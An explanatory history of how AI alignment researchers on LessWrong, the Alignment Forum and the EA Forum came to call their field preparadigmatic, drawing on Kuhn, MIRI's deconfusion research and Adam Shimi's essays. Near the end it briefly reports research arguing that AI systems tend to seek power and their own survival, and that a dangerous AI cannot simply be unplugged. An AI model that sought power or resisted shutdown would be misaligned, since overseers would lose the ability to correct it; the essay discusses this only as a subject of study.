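# How AI alignment came to be called preparadigmatic: forum writing from 2019 to 2023

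## What "preparadigmatic" means and where alignment was discussed

AI alignment is the field that aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Some researchers run experiments on machine-learning models, while others prove theorems about idealised agents or write essays about what the problem is. Between 2019 and 2023 a number of them, writing mostly on three web forums, came to describe their field as "preparadigmatic" (also "pre-paradigmatic"), meaning that its researchers did not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards of success.

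The word goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science. Kuhn himself used the adjective "pre-paradigm". Some forum writers went back to his text, though beginners in 2022 got a dictionary definition. Kuhn came to the idea of a paradigm while spending the academic year 1958–59 at a research centre where most of his colleagues were social scientists. He was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom argued about such things, though he doubted that they had firmer answers. He decided that natural scientists had paradigms, meaning achievements that everyone in a field recognised and that gave its members model problems and solutions.

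### Kuhn's sequence

In Kuhn's account, a science begins with several competing schools. Then one person or group produces an achievement striking enough to draw the next generation away from those schools, and open-ended enough to leave that generation plenty to do. This achievement is the first paradigm. The older schools lose their members, and the holdouts work in isolation.

Kuhn called work inside the paradigm normal science, and he compared it to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that someone doing a crossword or a chess problem expects to have a reasonable chance of solving it by familiar methods. Normal scientists measure constants more precisely, build apparatus to compare theory with nature, and extend the theory to neighbouring phenomena. One of Kuhn's examples is Coulomb's law of electrical attraction. Earlier experimenters had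 measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb knew to build a special apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

Scientists set aside most results that don't fit the paradigm. But if troublesome anomalies accumulate, or cast doubt on equipment that everyone uses, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn called revolutions "non-cumulative" because scientists give up some of what they had, including explanations they once counted as successes. Critics have found this pattern too neat. Stephen Toulmin argued that revisions of basic ideas are more common and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed. The discovery of DNA's structure also transformed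 biology without a preceding crisis.

A preparadigmatic field comes before all of this. Its researchers have never had an accepted framework, while scientists in a crisis have one that is failing them. The two situations are easy to confuse because people argue about fundamentals in both.

### Light and electricity

Kuhn's example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of light. Physics students now learn that light consists of photons, which behave partly like waves and partly like particles. Nineteenth-century students learned that it was a wave, and eighteenth-century students, following Newton's *Opticks*, learned that it was made of material particles. Each change was a revolution, but Kuhn found that before Newton there was no generally accepted view to overthrow. One school held that particles leave the visible body, another that the body modifies the medium between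 itself and the eye, and another that the medium interacts with something the eye gives off. Each school drew on a wider philosophy (Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic), emphasized the optical effects its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later.

Writers on optics in those centuries had no common beliefs to take for granted, so each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". Each could choose his supporting experiments fairly freely, because no standard set of phenomena had to be explained by every theory, and his book addressed the rival schools as much as nature. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew on this passage in 2021. Kuhn did not think these people were bad scientists, and Newton built on their concepts and techniques, but Kuhn called the net result of their activity "something less than science".

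Electricity shows how such a period can end. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters, although most of them read one another's work. Some took attraction as basic and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated the two as equally basic. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. This group had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion, but it alone had a reason to try bottling electricity. The result, in the early 1740s, was the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory. They accepted it even though it never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, and at some point between 1740 and 1780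 they stopped arguing about the foundations of their field.

The winners had a partial view and pursued it intensively. Kuhn doubted the alternative of gathering facts first and theorising later. Without a paradigm, he thought, every fact that might bear on a subject looks equally relevant. Seventeenth-century compilers in the tradition of Francis Bacon put useful observations about heat next to remarks on the warmth of dung heaps. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

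### Signs of a preparadigmatic field

Kuhn gave no formal test, but his two cases yield a short checklist for judging whether a field, alignment included, is preparadigmatic:

- Rival schools compete, and they differ over fundamentals.
- Researchers have no agreed body of facts to explain and no agreed methods, so each picks the observations that suit their own approach.
- Authors begin their major works from first principles and aim much of the argument at other schools.
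- No single achievement serves everyone as the model of good work.

The lack of a model achievement should weigh most, because it is close to Kuhn's definition of preparadigmatic. Disagreement by itself proves little. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a version of Franklin's theory with two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians were divided over the number for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could separate the versions, and both camps went on using Franklin's results. Chemists in the early nineteenth century likewise shared Dalton's rules about combining weights while they argued, sometimes bitterly, over whether atoms existed. A list of open disputes among alignment researchers would therefore not establish that their field was preparadigmatic. The case would also need evidence that the disputes kept them from building on one another's work.

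Kuhn also wrote that a field's first paradigm usually comes with specialist journals and societies, a place in the curriculum, and short articles for colleagues instead of books for general readers. He exempted medicine, technology and law because they exist to meet a need from outside the field. Alignment does too, so its courses and fellowships are poor evidence that it has a paradigm.

### Two senses of "paradigm"

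In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that his central term, "paradigm", had caused trouble. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, had found that the book used it in at least twenty-two different ways. Kuhn put most of the differences down to inconsistent style but said that two very different meanings remained.

In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a concrete solved problem that others use as a model. Physics students meet such models when they work through the inclined plane or the conical pendulum. Kuhn renamed these "exemplars". In the broad sense, a paradigm is the set of commitments that a scientific community shares, which Kuhn renamed the "disciplinary matrix". It includes the exemplars as well as formulas that nobody in the group disputes (force equals mass times acceleration), favoured pictures of the subject (gas molecules as tiny billiard balls) and values such as accuracy and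 simplicity.

"Preparadigmatic" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a field matures when somebody solves a problem so well that others copy the solution. In the broad sense, it matures when its members agree on concepts and standards, which they could conceivably do by talking. Kuhn thought the solution comes before the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a solution includes theories, procedures, instruments and a vocabulary, so people who accept it also come to agree on those. They then take new puzzles from the solution and judge new answers by how closely they resemble it. A plan to settle a field's definitions before solving its problems reverses this order.

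The term "pre-paradigm" fits less well after the postscript, in which Kuhn also revised his view and held that the early schools had paradigms of their own. He now thought that maturity brings a different sort of paradigm, one that lets researchers identify hard puzzles and be confident that skill will solve them. He had already called his division into periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic" in the 1962 preface. On the revised view, a single research programme in alignment could have its own exemplars and standards even if the field as a whole shared none.

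### Does the scheme fit alignment?

Kuhn was writing about natural science. In a guide to the book for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, K. Brad Wray says Kuhn saw the pattern in physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology. Alignment is at least partly mathematics and partly engineering, and neither fits the pattern easily. Kuhn set mathematics aside as a subject whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, so a theorem about idealised agents may belong to a mature discipline even if nobody agrees on how it relates to AI.

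W. P. S. Dias argued in *The Structural Engineer* that Kuhn's philosophy fits engineering better than it fits science, because engineers care more about dependable models for making safe artefacts than about whether their theories are true. Dias also observed that many different design paradigms have produced safe structures. If so, several approaches can coexist in an engineering field without anyone in it being confused, and rival schools are a weaker sign of immaturity there than they were in optics.

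There is also some reason to be suspicious of the label's appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kuhn's analysis was popular among people who wanted scientific standing, and the funding that goes with it, for new disciplines. If their fields were full of competing schools, they could point to his description of a science in its infancy. Kuhn did not encourage them. He thought that some of the social sciences might never sustain long periods of puzzle-solving, and he was surprised that the early disagreements in the natural sciences had ever gone away. Calling a field an infant science implies that it will mature, but Kuhn's histories cover only fields that did, so they cannot show how often that happens.

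### The three forums

LessWrong is a discussion site about improving reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on AI safety, started it in 2009. His essays attracted many readers who cared about both rationality and AI. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, which staff member Ruby first posted in June 2019, members may write about almost anything. Moderators decide which posts go on the front page, and each week they "curate" about three, which get a star and go out by email to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers by January 2025.

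Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. Members whose own posts and comments have earned more karma cast heavier votes, and anyone with an account can also cast a "strong" vote. Six points could therefore come from five people: one ordinary upvote, three strong upvotes worth two points each, and one downvote. Posts with high karma stay near the top of the page for longer. The FAQ asks members to upvote what they want to see more of, which may not be what they believe, and in July 2022 separate votes for agreement were still an experiment, confined to comments. High karma on an essay that calls alignment preparadigmatic is therefore good evidence that readers liked the essay, but much weaker evidence that they accepted the description.

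The LessWrong team opened the narrower AI Alignment Forum in late 2018 with 50 to 100 members from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and similar groups, and expected to add others slowly. Kuhn guessed that a working scientific community typically has about a hundred members, so the forum is a reasonable first place to look for one, though many people working on machine-learning safety published elsewhere. The forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference. They hoped the forum would help the field form good standards and methodologies.

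They also surveyed the people they had invited to the trial version, and 34 replied. The respondents rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methodology and background assumptions 4.1.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database. Alignment Forum posts appear automatically on LessWrong, with a second karma score from users who have voting rights on the Alignment Forum. Members can also promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. The Effective Altruism Forum is a separate site, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and AI is one of its many subjects. When the site relaunched, authors could only post links to their LessWrong essays because, as a commenter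 explained under *What's changing with the new Forum*, automatic copying depended on a shared database. The two sites later added a cross-posting button for authors with enough karma, but kept their comment sections separate. One essay can therefore appear on all three forums with three different scores, and anyone who counts uses of "preparadigmatic" across them risks counting the same author several times.

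### Word, idea and argument

A writer who opens with "since alignment is preparadigmatic" and moves on to something else has used the word, which is evidence only of the word's spread. Another writer may express the idea by complaining that alignment researchers cannot agree on what problem they are solving, without mentioning paradigms or Kuhn. That writer may never have met the term, so the complaint does not count towards its spread. Someone can also argue that alignment is preparadigmatic without using the word, but this requires giving reasons to think that the field is in the state Kuhn described, for instance by showing that two groups of researchers cannot use each other's results because they disagree about what would count as success.

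## MIRI's talk of confusion and the first uses of the label, 2018 to 2020

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came close to calling alignment preparadigmatic without using the word. *2018 Update*, which Nate Soares (2018) wrote with other MIRI staff, announced new research directions and a policy of keeping most results private. Soares also wrote that MIRI, though worried about human extinction, spent its time on logic and decision theory because people who think about alignment, himself included, were still confused about what the problem is.

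The work Soares had to justify went back to MIRI's first research agenda, published in 2014, on agent foundations. Much of it concerned embedded agency. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an AI acting in the real world is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, it has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical description of such a reasoner. They did not expect the description to show engineers how to build a safe system. Soares referred readers to "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a world where people try to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Stronger engines would do little to help them, because they could not work out where to point the rocket. John Wentworth's 2021 claim that agency is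 fundamentally confusing belongs to the same line of thought.

### Deconfusion

MIRI called the remedy deconfusion, which Soares described as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed. He could do this without being as good a mathematician as the best of 1700, because one person can pass deconfusion on to another.

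Soares's second example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it and compressed the notes into three lines. Soares argued that the field could build quickly once researchers could communicate the intuitions accurately. He thought MIRI's own research was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes, and he did not expect a theory of alignment to compress as well as Maxwell's did.

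He also gave an example from his own field. In 1998, conversations about AI risk kept returning to the same objections, such as that the economy was already superintelligent or that "we could just unplug it". Even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said things that now sound confused. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Soares observed that machine-learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after its main proponents had sorted out their concepts. But machine learning also advanced a great deal over the same period, which might explain the scientists' interest just as well.

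MIRI's showpiece was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could sensibly assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares was excited that people at MIRI could now write down a theory of this kind, which none of them could do a few years earlier. He was not especially excited by any one algorithm or theorem in the paper, which he regarded as a record of having become less confused. He admitted that it had no practical use for machine-learning researchers and was not yet meant to have one.

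### Half the battle

Soares connected these examples to alignment through the words "optimization" and "aiming". He expected powerful AI to apply enormous optimizing force to the world, and thought that the larger the force, the more precisely researchers must aim it. But he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining what he meant by either word, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused.

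Soares illustrated the confusion with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, programs that play chess and Go. Nobody worries that they will take over the world, partly because they reason about a board and not about the world. Some alignment difficulties should therefore appear only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", but it is hard to say what that phrase means. It cannot mean that the system considers possibilities that literally include reality, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world without any notion that equations might describe it. Perhaps the system has to build a small model of the whole of reality, but then somebody has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled ideas about a forest full of spirits count as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that even these questions were badly put.

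He concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that nobody could yet name this one. He also gave two reasons for urgency. Some confusions can be resolved only after others, so adding people will not necessarily shorten the work. And developers can build general AI without understanding any of this, just as evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. The resulting humans enjoy ice cream and use birth control instead of maximising their offspring.

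Soares came closest to the later label when he defended secrecy. He wrote that people who did "early-stage scientific work" were often solitary or isolated, perhaps because this spared them from "repeatedly translating ideas into the current language others are using". The passage fits oddly with Kuhn, because a field in which everyone else shares a language sounds like one that has a paradigm, with MIRI outside it.

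The secrecy also makes the field harder to diagnose. Rob Bensinger linked the update on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace commented that the policy made sense for an organisation that cared only about research progress, but he thought it was very bad for building a field. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related questions, feared duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Researchers in Kuhn's early schools disagreed even though they read one another's work, but if alignment researchers after 2018 failed to build on MIRI's new work, the simplest explanation is that they had not seen it.

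### The field guide

By March 2019 MIRI's research team had also published the *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019), which gave newcomers advice and was written for MIRIx chapters, local groups that met to work on alignment. The guide does not contain the word "preparadigmatic" either. It recommends that members start by listing whatever they don't know how to do or feel confused about. Anyone who can't think of a question should announce that they must know how to solve the whole problem, and then describe the solution until they get stuck. The group then picks the question that seems most interesting and works on it until the vague claims have become statements that are definitely true or false.

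The authors wanted "a field full of explorers, not exploiters", and advised readers to replace "What are the open questions in this field?" with "What are my questions in this field?" They suggested that a group spend fewer than half of its meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, on existing material. They ended by leaving readers to think about how progress gets made at all.

Kuhn's physics students start from solved problems, whereas MIRI's recruits were to choose their own starting points, much as writers on optics did before Newton. That resemblance probably explains why the 2022 series "Paradigm-building" linked to the guide. But MIRI's reasons were mostly about learning: there is always more to read, beginners defer too much to authority, and people understand a subject better when they pursue what puzzles them. A good supervisor might give the same advice to a new student of number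 theory, an established field. The guide also assumed that a finished piece of work would be a formal question or a proof, a standard inherited from mathematics. It shows how MIRI thought newcomers should work, but it is weak evidence about the state of the field.

### Explicit uses before 2021

Few explicit uses of the label for AI safety are on record from before 2021, and none of them appears to have introduced it. Adam Shimi remarked in 2021 that the topic had mostly been discussed in private, so the written record probably understates how common the word was.

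One of the earliest uses of the label described a neighbouring subject, AI policy and strategy. Carrick Flynn recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), he wrote about how humanity should manage the arrival of advanced AI, including arms races, international trust and the openness of research. He thought this work needed "disentanglement research", which he defined as untangling ideas in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, where researchers have not yet pinned down the main concepts, questions and methods. He put "pre-paradigmatic" in quotation marks, as people do with a term they have picked up elsewhere. The EA Forum's topic page *Disentanglement research* preserves the definition and dates it to 27 September 2017.

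He used the adjective only in a definition, but he argued that AI strategy was in the state it describes. He listed questions that fell outside most existing research paradigms, and reported that he and some much more capable people had struggled to disentangle them. He thought most policy work would have to wait until somebody succeeded, because nobody could tell whether, for example, a national AI laboratory was a good idea. The page is now marked "No longer endorsed". One critic of disentanglement research objected that AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are complex organisations that people understand from the bottom up. The critic wrote that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes.

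In a footnote to the passage about 1998 and *Superintelligence*, Soares recommended Flynn's post for more discussion of deconfusion. Flynn had named Bostrom as his example of someone excellent at disentangling, and had used "pre-paradigmatic" to describe the kind of area where such work is needed. A reader who followed the footnote in 2018 would have seen the word there, although Soares did not adopt it himself.

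A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the label to alignment itself while defending a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and increased its support to $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. A critic on the forum asked why the funder had not published an open call with precise questions, appointed a panel of experts and set milestones. The defender replied that this would be excellent but very hard because alignment was "in a pre-paradigmatic stage", in which people did not agree on what research should look like and could not formally specify the field's questions. As evidence, the defender said that Yudkowsky had needed three years of writing to convey some core intuitions, and then only to a small set of people. The defender also said that Paul Christiano, then one of the best-known alignment researchers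 outside MIRI, had not written a broadly understandable account of his plans, supposedly for similar reasons.

This is the most fully argued of the early uses. The speaker named two of Kuhn's signs and drew a practical conclusion from them. The critic answered that even in such a period, according to Kuhn, scientists in rival schools share values by which to judge a proposal. Alfred Wegener, for example, was too confident of continental drift when he proposed it in 1912, but other geologists could have seen that the idea was worth pursuing. The critic added that if the label excused a research group from stating its standards, any crackpot could claim it too. The critic seems to me to be right on the narrow point that a lack of agreed questions is no reason to choose MIRI over somebody else, though it does explain why a funder cannot run an ordinary competition.

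By autumn 2019, a commenter on the same forum could use the word without defending it. The comment was on a post announcing grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work to reduce risks to humanity's future. The commenter was sceptical of grantees who did private research and never published. They allowed that a good record in other technical fields counted for something, but said "the pre-paradigmatic nature of Alignment research" made it a less reliable guide to who would do well. They did not mention Kuhn, and assumed that readers would understand the description and agree with it.

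Grantmakers also used MIRI's vocabulary. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), fund manager Alex Zhu described a $20,000 grant to Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, as support for "independent deconfusion research for AI safety". Siegenfeld wanted better formal tools for analysing complex systems at different scales. A MIRI researcher had recommended him, and MIRI researchers were going to evaluate the resulting paper. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, had written in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) that "we are confused about what counts as progress and what specific problems need solving". He was recommending a grant for forecasting software and was talking about improving the long-term future in general, not just alignment.

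Nobody at MIRI connected confusion with the preparadigmatic label in the update or the field guide. Dovetail, a later agent-foundations group, did so in *Pre-paradigmatic*, which explains that people often describe alignment as preparadigmatic and that this is why the group frames many of its problems as deconfusion.

### Confusion as evidence

MIRI's confusion may not have reflected the state of the field, since much of the evidence for it was introspective. Replying under Bensinger's post, John Maxwell thought that MIRI had caused some of its own confusion by using "optimization" in two senses. Machine-learning researchers use the word almost exclusively for finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. The algorithms for the two are often quite different, so anyone who uses one word for both is likely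 to get muddled. Maxwell's distinction clarifies Soares's main question but doesn't answer it. Soares wanted to know whether optimising a system in the first sense, by training it to score well on some goal, would produce a system that pursues that goal in the second sense.

The historical examples support the label less than they seem to. According to Kuhn, electricians had stopped arguing about the foundations of their subject by 1780, and Faraday was born in 1791. Maxwell therefore cleared up a confusion in a field that already had a paradigm. In a footnote, Soares added Lagrange and Hamilton's reworking of Newton's laws and Cauchy's overhaul of calculus, which also improved mature subjects. Cantor worked in mathematics, which Kuhn thought had acquired its first paradigms in prehistory. These cases support Soares's claim that better concepts can spread fast and speed up research, but they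 also show that researchers can be deeply confused even when their field is not preparadigmatic. The examples are also all successes, and such a list is unlikely to include someone whose intuitions never turned into a theory. Pace, who quoted the examples under Bensinger's post, asked whether this picture of how insights arise might itself be confused.

Soares conceded that other people did not talk about finding these topics confusing, and that most of them "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI got excited about logical induction. His best answer is the story about 1998. The people who said that we could just unplug a dangerous AI did not feel confused either, and their mistake became obvious only after someone had worked out better concepts. He noted elsewhere that a deconfusing result usually sounds obviously true once stated, which would make the earlier confusion hard to see afterward.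 I think this is a good reason not to take other researchers' confidence at face value. It isn't enough to show that the confusion extended beyond MIRI, because it lets MIRI count both agreement and disagreement as signs that the field is confused.

The funder's difficulties are better evidence, because they do not depend on how anyone at MIRI felt. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its technical advisers thought that the agent-foundations agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. They agreed that the agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy recalled that at the time of that first grant it had also struggled to evaluate the technical quality of MIRI's output. If an informed outside funder cannot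 tell whether a leading alignment group's work is good, there is no standard for judging it, or at least none that the funder and the group share.

Even this fits more than one diagnosis. Alignment may have been a field of rival schools with no common standard for judging work. Or the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley may have been settling into a shared approach based on machine learning, while MIRI was a holdout of the kind Kuhn described, pursuing older questions in isolation. MIRI could have ruled out the second possibility only by showing that the other teams also lacked an achievement they could all build on. Soares asserted that a general AI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its robustness. But he made no detailed comparison with the other three teams, which he recommended to readers as good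 places to work.

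## Adam Shimi's essays on how alignment research produces knowledge, 2021

In early 2021 Adam Shimi, who had done his PhD on the theory of distributed computing, wrote on the Alignment Forum that alignment had no paradigm in Kuhn's sense. His essay, "Epistemological Framing for AI Alignment Research", starts with a reader who finds a new post on the forum and wonders how it fits with the rest of the field. Shimi usually guessed from the author's name and some keywords which school a post belonged to, such as Paul Christiano's kind of research or MIRI's work on embedded agency, but he thought this was a weak way to understand the post.

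Shimi wrote that a reader in complexity theory hardly needs to know who wrote a paper. The field studies how many steps or other resources it takes to solve a computational problem, and its papers usually contain one of a few types of result. An author may prove that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, that it is among the hardest in its class, or that a new algorithm solves it. Students learn how to read each type and how it helps with the field's main project of defining classes of problems and showing that they differ. Shimi concluded that, in Kuhn's terms, complexity theory "is paradigmatic and AI Alignment isn't".

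Shimi used "paradigm" broadly, to mean shared assumptions about theories, interesting problems and how to judge solutions. He did not use the word "preparadigmatic", which suggests that a paradigm will follow, and he spent much of the essay arguing that alignment should not settle on a single paradigm.

The comparison is too favourable to complexity theory. Shimi had trained in a neighbouring part of theoretical computer science, and Kuhn treated mathematics as a special case. Sorting posts by author also doesn't show that researchers disagree about fundamentals, since they might just have different specialities.

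### Room for several paradigms

Shimi began by stating the problem as "Make AIs well-behaved" and deliberately left both terms vague. "AIs" meant whatever AI-related systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" meant whatever people actually want those systems to do. Researchers can try to define either term, or explore the consequences of a definition, which are rarely obvious. They can also assume definitions of both terms and try to solve the resulting problem.

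Forecasts of when and how advanced AI will arrive help to define "AIs", and much ordinary research on deep learning explores one definition. Shimi compared this side of the work to natural science because it concerns things that people physically build. Work on "well-behaved" reminded him more of theoretical computer science, which takes a philosophical idea and makes it formal. His examples of work on solutions each combine an assumption about "AIs" with one about "well-behaved":

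| "AIs" | "Well-behaved" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning models that answer questions | Answering as a person would who could consult many copies of themself | Iterated amplification, a training method proposed by Christiano |
| Deep reinforcement-learning systems | Acting in line with observed human behaviour | Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone does not reveal people's preferences, even to someone who favours simple explanations |
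| Agents embedded in the world they reason about | Handling uncertainty about logic in a reasonable way | MIRI's logical induction |

Shimi did not think all research would fit his scheme. The logical induction paper both defines a standard and meets it, and John Wentworth's research on abstraction is too general to fit. Shimi mainly wanted authors to say which meanings they were assuming. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had independently made a similar request, that each piece of research come with a model of what AI will look like and a model of how it will go wrong.

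If this structure works, the alignment schools were less opposed than the opening of the essay suggests. Before Newton, the rival schools of optics gave incompatible accounts of the same light. The results in the table concern different systems and goals, so all of them can be correct, and a researcher from one school could accept another's proof. The schools would still have a serious disagreement about which assumptions match the AI that people will build, and therefore about which results are relevant.

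### Two ways to get a paradigm too early

Shimi wrote that several people wanted to make alignment paradigmatic. He could see two straightforward ways of doing it and objected to both.

One approach was to choose a fundamental abstraction, most likely agency, and study it until the solution to alignment became obvious. Computability has a paradigm like this. Its researchers accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything that is physically computable, so they can study Turing machines instead of every possible computer. Shimi valued similar work on agency. But he thought that a field's first paradigm is usually badly suited to the questions that later paradigms treat as fundamental, and that moving from one paradigm to the next takes decades at best. If dangerous AI might arrive sooner, the field could not put all its effort into one abstraction.

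The alternative was to fix the meanings of "AIs" and "well-behaved" and have everyone work on the resulting problem. Researchers would then have a clear target, but perhaps the wrong one, and nobody would be left to improve the definitions. Shimi thought the field knew too little to choose definitions, especially for "well-behaved".

This second worry depends on the assumption that a field can adopt a paradigm by decision. But electricians adopted Franklin's theory because he had explained the Leyden jar. Shimi's warning therefore applies to funders and research leaders who might standardise the problem early. It applies less to a paradigm that researchers adopt because it solves a problem.

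### The exchange in the comments

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose posts on AI timelines Shimi had cited, asked who wanted to make alignment paradigmatic and asked for links. Shimi had none, because he had seen the topic come up "in personal conversation, not really in published posts". He did not want to name people who had discussed it with him on a call or in a chat.

Another commenter had heard lots of people say that alignment was preparadigmatic, and that this made it confusing and hard to navigate, but knew of nobody who was pushing for a paradigm soon. The commenter suspected that Shimi had mistaken complaints about the lack of a paradigm for proposals to establish one soon.

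The label was evidently familiar in conversation by early 2021, at least in these two people's circles. Carrick Flynn and the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who defended MIRI's grant had given written reasons for similar descriptions, but nobody in this exchange mentioned those reasons. People were passing the idea on by word of mouth, which left sceptics no text to check or answer. The two disagreed about whether the speakers were describing the field or trying to change it. Their accounts do not show how many people used the word or how many of those people had read Kuhn.

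Kokotajlo also objected that Shimi's structure was an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic. In his view, research clumps together to varying degrees, and people draw field boundaries partly around the clumps. A field can therefore be more or less paradigmatic, and large paradigms can contain smaller ones. Shimi wanted more developed paradigms for the parts of alignment and an overall structure to connect them, which would make the whole field more paradigmatic too. Kokotajlo liked the proposal and called it a safe first step.

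Shimi basically agreed. His previous draft had argued outright that alignment should become paradigmatic, and he had rewritten it to hint that his structure was the right way to do this.

Kokotajlo suggested recasting the essay as a warning against *premature* paradigms, but Shimi resisted. He said it was too early to choose, but he also wanted separate paradigms for "AIs", for "well-behaved" and for solutions because alignment exists to solve a problem, which would still be true when the field was older. On this view, alignment would not become the single-paradigm science that the word "preparadigmatic" leads people to expect. A commenter who thought of alignment as engineering found this natural, since programmers can write the same program with loops or with recursion, and it would be a nuisance if everyone had to describe their work in terms of one.

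Kokotajlo asked what anyone should do differently. He saw Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the work of Christiano and MIRI as attempts to build a paradigm that everyone might eventually follow, and he didn't think people should stop making them. Shimi replied that the confusion came from treating these as whole paradigms. He thought readers should take each one apart to see where the proposals agreed on what "AIs" or "well-behaved" meant and where they didn't. He planned to try this out with two colleagues by reviewing Alignment Forum posts, including some that fitted the structure badly. Kokotajlo pointed out that the reviewers would be judging the structure's usefulness subjectively. Shimi said he had recruited people who could be quite critical of it.

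Shah wrote in a draft summary for his Alignment Newsletter that researchers were "not yet sufficiently deconfused" to commit to a specific paradigm. He was combining MIRI's term "deconfused" with Kuhn's term "paradigm."

### A disease that does not exist yet

In October 2021 Shimi turned from how alignment research fits together to how it can produce knowledge. *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021) asks readers to imagine having to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so they can't collect data on it or test drugs against it. Alignment looked even more hopeless to him, because the problem is unprecedented and the technology that would cause it, human-level or transformative AI, did not exist yet either.

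Shimi used the term "epistemic strategy" for a way of producing knowledge. He described the main strategy of science as "say something about the world, then check if the world agrees". Scientists often find inventive ways to check. Astronomers can't see a black hole, for example, but they can detect the light from matter falling into one. Engineers also try the best solution they can think of, see how it fails and try again. Alignment researchers could experiment on existing models or on toy problems, but they had to argue that the results would carry over to much more capable systems. They might also get only one attempt at the real problem.

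Shimi thought that experiments were still useful but had lost their usual authority, and he disowned an earlier draft that had come close to calling them useless. He thought researchers should therefore use every strategy they could find and explain why each one deserved trust. Otherwise, he expected machine-learning researchers to assume that familiar methods would produce relevant results, outsiders to dismiss theoretical work just for looking strange, and theorists to dismiss experiments just for using current systems. He had also met students who knew the field's vocabulary but had trouble contributing, and he blamed teaching that skipped over the differences between these strategies.

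Shimi took his examples from theoretical computer science. One concerned the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Alex Turner and colleagues had made this precise by describing a goal as a set of rewards attached to situations and considering every variant that moves the same rewards to different situations. In environments with certain symmetries, most of the variants favour seeking power. Shimi compared this to a puzzle about the simplex algorithm, which is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained that the bad inputs are like steep, narrow peaks in a flat landscape, so a slight random change to the input usually moves it off the peak. According to Shimi, goals that do not encourage power-seeking are also narrow peaks, but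 designers want to land on one.

The comparison suggests three ways to attack Turner's argument. A critic could argue that designers do not choose goals at random and might aim for the peaks, that they might choose from a smaller set of goals in which the peaks are wider, or that Turner should have counted only goals that differ slightly from the original.

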